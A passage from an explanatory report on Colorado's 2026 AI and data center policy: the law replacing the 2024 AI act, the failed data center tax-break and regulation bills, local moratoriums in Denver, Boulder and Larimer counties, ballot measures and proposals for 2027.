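The new law drops the 2024 law's requirements that the company take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and complete impact assessments. This is a big change because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software ranked everyone else. An applicant might find that the software had the wrong employment dates, but would struggle to find out that it ranks older applicants lower. The 2024 law required the company to look for that pattern. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, and SB26-189 sets out how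 courts should divide the blame between the developer and the company using the product.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed.

After the survey, Attorney General Phil Weiser's department published draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, asking for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organizations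 asked for stronger rules.

Legislators also passed several narrower AI laws in 2026. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, describes one that protects children who use chatbots, partly through suicide prevention measures. Others restrict AI in psychotherapy and regulate how health insurers use it to review treatment. Polis vetoed a bill that would have stopped companies from using surveillance data to set individual prices or wages.

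These laws address only some of the concerns in Magellan's survey. Voters who distrust AI companies may welcome the right to a human review. SB26-189 applies when AI helps decide who gets a job, but it doesn't stop employers from replacing their staff with AI, which is closer to what the 77% who expect job losses have in mind.

### Two data center bills

The legislature considered two data center bills in 2026. HB26-1030 offered tax breaks to attract data centers, while SB26-102 would have set conditions for building large ones. The table follows the Colorado General Assembly's *Data Center & Utility Modernization* (2026) and *Large-Load Data Centers* (2026), which summarize the bills as introduced.

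| | HB26-1030 | SB26-102 |
|---|---|---|
| Which data centers | Those investing at least $250 million within five years | New ones above 30 MW, and existing ones adding more than 30 MW |
| State tax break | No sales or use tax on qualifying purchases for 20 years, with a possible 10 more | None |
| Electricity | An energy efficiency certificate | Enough renewable power to cover a full year's use from 2031 |
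| Grid costs | New ways for utilities to finance construction for large customers | Payment up front or through a contract of at least 15 years |
| Water | A plan for using water well | Water management rules and yearly public reporting |
| Workers | Prevailing wages, apprenticeships and new full-time jobs | Labor standards |
| Committee vote to end the bill | 11–2 on May 7 | 9–0 on May 11 |

Representative Alex Valdez of Denver led the effort for HB26-1030. Labor unions supported the bill because they wanted the construction work. The data center industry also supported it, arguing that Colorado was losing projects to states that already offered an exemption. In Route Fifty's *Bill to provide tax breaks for data centers reintroduced by Colorado lawmakers* (2026), Jacob Bock of the Denver developer Tract said that some of his colleagues had worked at companies such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft,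 and that Colorado was first on all of their lists of states to build in. He said the lack of an exemption was the barrier.

Bock's company would have gained from the bill, but his claim has some support. TSS Colorado's *Death of second data-center bill ends all talk of incentives or safeguards* (2026) reports that 10 data center companies are headquartered in Colorado, and none of them was working on an in-state project big enough to qualify.

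A company that spent the minimum $250 million to qualify, all of it on exempt equipment, would have saved about $7 million at first, and more each time it replaced its servers. Cities could have kept charging their own sales taxes unless they chose to join the exemption.

Senator Cathy Kipp of Fort Collins and Representative Kyle Brown of Louisville sponsored SB26-102. Its supporters included Conservation Colorado, the environmental law group Earthjustice and AARP, which represents older Americans. The Denver Gazette reports that AARP wanted fairness for households that pay electricity bills, while industry representatives said the bill's requirements would deter investment and were too strict for buildings that need power around the clock.

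Much of that disagreement concerned a rule called hourly matching. A data center can buy as much renewable electricity as it uses in a year and still depend on gas plants every night. For example, CoreSite's Denver site would use 657,000 megawatt-hours a year at full capacity, which an operator might match by buying the output of a 300 MW solar farm. The farm could produce about four times what the data center needed at noon, but it would produce nothing at midnight.

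SB26-102 directed the state's Public Utilities Commission to decide by mid-2030 how much of a data center's electricity use could feasibly be matched hour by hour. That share would become mandatory in 2031. Hourly matching would do more for the climate than annual matching, but it would cost more because the operator would need batteries, wind power or another source for the night. A developer would have had to commit to a site years before knowing how much hourly matching would be required.

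The bill would also have protected "disproportionately impacted communities", a legal term for places such as low-income neighborhoods with heavy pollution. Before building there, a developer would have had to study the combined effects of its project and existing pollution, hold public hearings and sign an agreement to benefit the community.

### How both bills died

Valdez tried to win over environmental groups with a 58-page amendment but gave up in early May. KUNC's *Effort to attract data centers to Colorado with tax incentives fails* (2026) quotes him as calling the failure "a signal to industry that Colorado remains closed". House Majority Leader Monica Duran, an original cosponsor, had already taken her name off the bill.

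Kipp then tried to combine the two approaches. Her rewrite kept environmental rules and let companies compete each year for two 15-year tax exemptions. Judges would consider clean energy, water efficiency, job quality and community benefits. She sent the new version to legislators over the last weekend of the session, and several senators told her they didn't want to remake such an important bill with three days left.

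Both bills had more support than the committee votes suggest. Each bill's sponsor asked the committee to postpone it indefinitely, which is how Colorado legislators kill a bill. Lisa Cutter, the committee's chair, joined the 9–0 vote against SB26-102 even though she was "incredibly discouraged" that the state would have no data center policy.

The bills failed mainly because Democrats disagreed. Environmental groups and labor unions, both important to the party, wanted different bills. Polis, also a Democrat, favored attracting data centers, so he might not have signed a bill with strict rules and no incentives.

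Rejecting both data center bills was probably closer to what most voters wanted on tax breaks than on rules. Kipp and other legislators heard from far more constituents who wanted to ban incentives than who wanted to offer them. Kiowa County Press' *Both Colorado data center bills rejected in final days* (2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count showing that lawmakers in at least 28 of the 38 states with these incentives had considered rolling them back that year. But Colorado households got none of the protection on utility bills that SB26-102 offered, and had to rely on the utilities commission's review of Xcel's terms for large customers.

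### Local moratoriums before the survey

Some local governments had acted before the bills failed. In January 2026, Larimer County, which had no specific rules for data centers, stopped accepting data center applications for land outside its cities and towns. In July the commissioners extended the moratorium to February 25, 2027.

Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, announced in February that the city would consider a moratorium on new data centers. The city council approved one unanimously on May 18, a week after SB26-102 died. Rocky Mountain Voice reports that the moratorium stops new data center permits and site development applications for a year while a working group considers water, noise, air quality and location.

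Opposition to CoreSite helped prompt the Denver moratorium, but it came too late to stop the company's first building. KSUT's *Colorado lawmakers reject environmentalist-backed effort to regulate data centers* (2026) describes that building as less than a block from a park, a health clinic and affordable housing for older people. CoreSite planned 14 backup diesel generators for the site. The city had already zoned the land for industry, so the council never voted on the project.

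Jefferson County, west of Denver, and the city of Longmont had also moved to limit data centers by mid-June, according to *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?* (Booth, 2026). *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data centers* (Wilson, 2026) reported on the pauses on August 10, two weeks before the Magellan interviews began. The survey therefore can't have caused the early moratoriums, but the moratoriums and the news about them may have influenced respondents' answers. A Longmont voter who learned that the city had paused data centers might reasonably conclude that there was cause for worry.

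Some places were more welcoming. Colorado Springs was moving ahead with its 50 MW project in the old Intel factory, and the city and county of Pueblo had supported discounted electricity for large new customers.

The Denver Focal's *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026) reports that, according to the Colorado Municipal League, at least 18 of the league's 269 member cities and towns had adopted data center moratoriums by the end of November. This 7% share isn't good evidence that the rest would accept a data center, because many of them are small towns that no data center company has ever approached.

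### Aurora, Boulder County and Larimer County after the survey

In Aurora, the state's third-largest city, politicians argued through November about a project called Trident. Mayor Mike Coffman, a former Republican congressman, sought a data center moratorium (Harford, 2026, *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs*). A push for a moratorium failed within days, while a ban on tax incentives for data centers advanced (Harford, 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*). Council member Alison Coombs pointed out that the council could already vote on every such incentive. By November 18, the council faced votes on another proposed moratorium and on a rule about relocating Trident (Sentinel Colorado, 2026, *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote*).

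Boulder County went much further. On November 10, its commissioners voted unanimously to limit data centers to 50 kilowatts, which ended the county's moratorium (VandenEinde (2026), in *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers*). Fifty kilowatts is 0.05 MW, about what 50 microwave ovens use. A single rack of the newest AI chips can draw more than twice that. The limit still allows a small business to run a server room, but it rules out nearly everything people usually call a data center.

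Larimer County's draft rules would ban only data centers of 30 MW or more, a limit 600 times as high as Boulder County's. The NoCo Herald's *Larimer County draft rules would ban data centers of 30 megawatts* (2026) describes three sizes below that:

- **Micro or edge**, under 1 MW. These could be secondary uses in several urban zones, for example a computer room in an office building.
- **Small**, from 1 MW to just under 10 MW. These could go in industrial zones after a review by county staff.
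- **Large**, from 10 MW to just under 30 MW. These could also go in industrial zones, after a fuller review.

The draft would keep data centers at least 1,000 feet from homes, schools, hospitals, parks and many other places. It would also forbid evaporative cooling.

In the county's own survey, 94% of the 6,677 respondents opposed a data center, but they made up less than 2% of the county's population. The commissioners still chose a milder rule than Boulder County's. Their draft includes something for both the 55% of Colorado voters who support construction bans and the 26% who prefer new zoning rules.

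Larimer County's rules aren't final. The planning commission is due to hold a hearing on December 16 and the county commissioners on January 11, about six weeks before the moratorium expires.

### What a county can and cannot forbid

A Colorado county can use zoning to control the type, location and size of buildings, but only on unincorporated land. Boulder County's limit doesn't apply inside Longmont or the city of Boulder, which make their own rules. A developer whose land borders a town can also ask the town to annex it. If the town agrees, its rules replace the county's, so even a countywide ban might not stop a data center there.

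A county can't set electricity rates. Larimer's draft would make applicants describe how a data center might affect other customers' bills, but staff told the commissioners that the county couldn't enforce protections against higher rates. The state utilities commission sets rates for Xcel's customers. So if Larimer bans a 40 MW data center and the developer builds it in another part of Xcel's territory, the county's Xcel customers could still help pay for the new power plants.

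The county also has limited control over the source of a data center's electricity. A county presentation described a requirement for at least 80% renewable energy, but staff said a data center buying from an existing utility would get that utility's mix of energy sources. The requirement would matter most for a data center that generated its own power or bought it directly from a wind or solar company.

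Colorado law also lets local governments require a special permit for certain projects with effects beyond the site, such as major power lines. This authority is known as 1041 powers, after the number of a 1974 bill. Under Larimer's draft, a data center's power infrastructure may need such a permit if it is large enough. For the data center itself, staff preferred ordinary local review, which already allows the county to reject a project.

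### The November elections

Weiser, a Democrat, won the election for governor on November 3 and takes office in January. He said afterward that a law regulating data centers was among the first he wanted to sign, and that it should protect people from higher electric bills. "The public is demanding it," he told reporters. He also sees data centers as a source of jobs in Pueblo and northwestern Colorado, where coal plants are due to close, and is open to tax incentives there. But he doesn't want to force a data center on a town that opposes it.

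Weiser's victory is weak evidence of what voters think about data centers, because people choose a governor for many reasons and Colorado usually elects Democrats. The 579 ads Politico counted in competitive races nationwide are also weak evidence. They show that campaigns thought attacking data centers would win votes, but not how many votes the attacks won.

Local ballot measures are much better evidence because people voted on data centers directly. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

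Colorado probably wasn't among the 10 states. Councils and commissioners imposed all the Colorado restrictions described here without a public vote, so there is no direct test of Magellan's 82% figure.

Ballot measures elsewhere support the basic finding that most people oppose a local data center. A ballot measure counts everyone who votes, so the result can't come from a pollster reaching too many opponents. Voters also knew that the outcome would have consequences, unlike a survey answer.

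But a near sweep could happen with opposition well below 82%. Suppose the average town voted 62% against data centers, with a standard deviation of 6 points across towns. About 98% of towns, or 40 out of 41, would then have a majority against. These numbers are invented, but 62% is close to the results of several of the national polls.

The 41 places weren't typical, either. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where a company has proposed a project or opponents have organized. Opposition could be lower in other towns because nobody has campaigned against a data center, or because the town badly needs the tax revenue. The votes are good evidence that opposition persists in a real dispute, but not that every town in Colorado would vote the same way.

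### Proposals for 2027

The legislature's next session opens on January 11, and members are preparing at least two data center bills. A third is likely.

Representative Junie Joseph of Boulder is drafting a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, which would last until the state has comprehensive rules on water, energy costs and harm to communities. In July, the Colorado Coalition for Livable Climate's *CCLC Hyperscale Data Center Policy Goals* (2026) had called for a statewide moratorium and urged local governments to adopt their own in the meantime.

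The effect of Joseph's bill would depend on its definition of hyperscale. It would stop a project the size of CoreSite's if it used SB26-102's threshold of 30 MW, but not if the threshold were 100 MW. At 100 MW, it might stop very little that anyone currently plans to build in Colorado.

Kipp and Brown are working on a new version of SB26-102. They have kept talking to unions, developers and technology companies since May and have been in touch with Weiser's team, but haven't said how the bill will differ from their failed compromise. The Colorado Municipal League says the state could also give local governments a framework for regulating data centers, which would help small towns that have no staff to write complicated rules.

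Kipp expects a competing bill with tax incentives like those in HB26-1030, though Valdez can't sponsor it because he has reached his term limit. She doubts that legislators will want to subsidize "some of the wealthiest companies in the history of the planet" when data centers are so unpopular.

A bill that protects electricity customers looks most likely to pass. Weiser has asked for one, and legislators from both parties are hearing about data centers from constituents. Statewide tax breaks look much less likely than they did under Polis. A smaller tax exemption for towns losing coal plants has a better chance because the unions and Weiser might both support it. Kipp and Brown would still have to persuade the environmental groups that turned down Valdez's offer in May.
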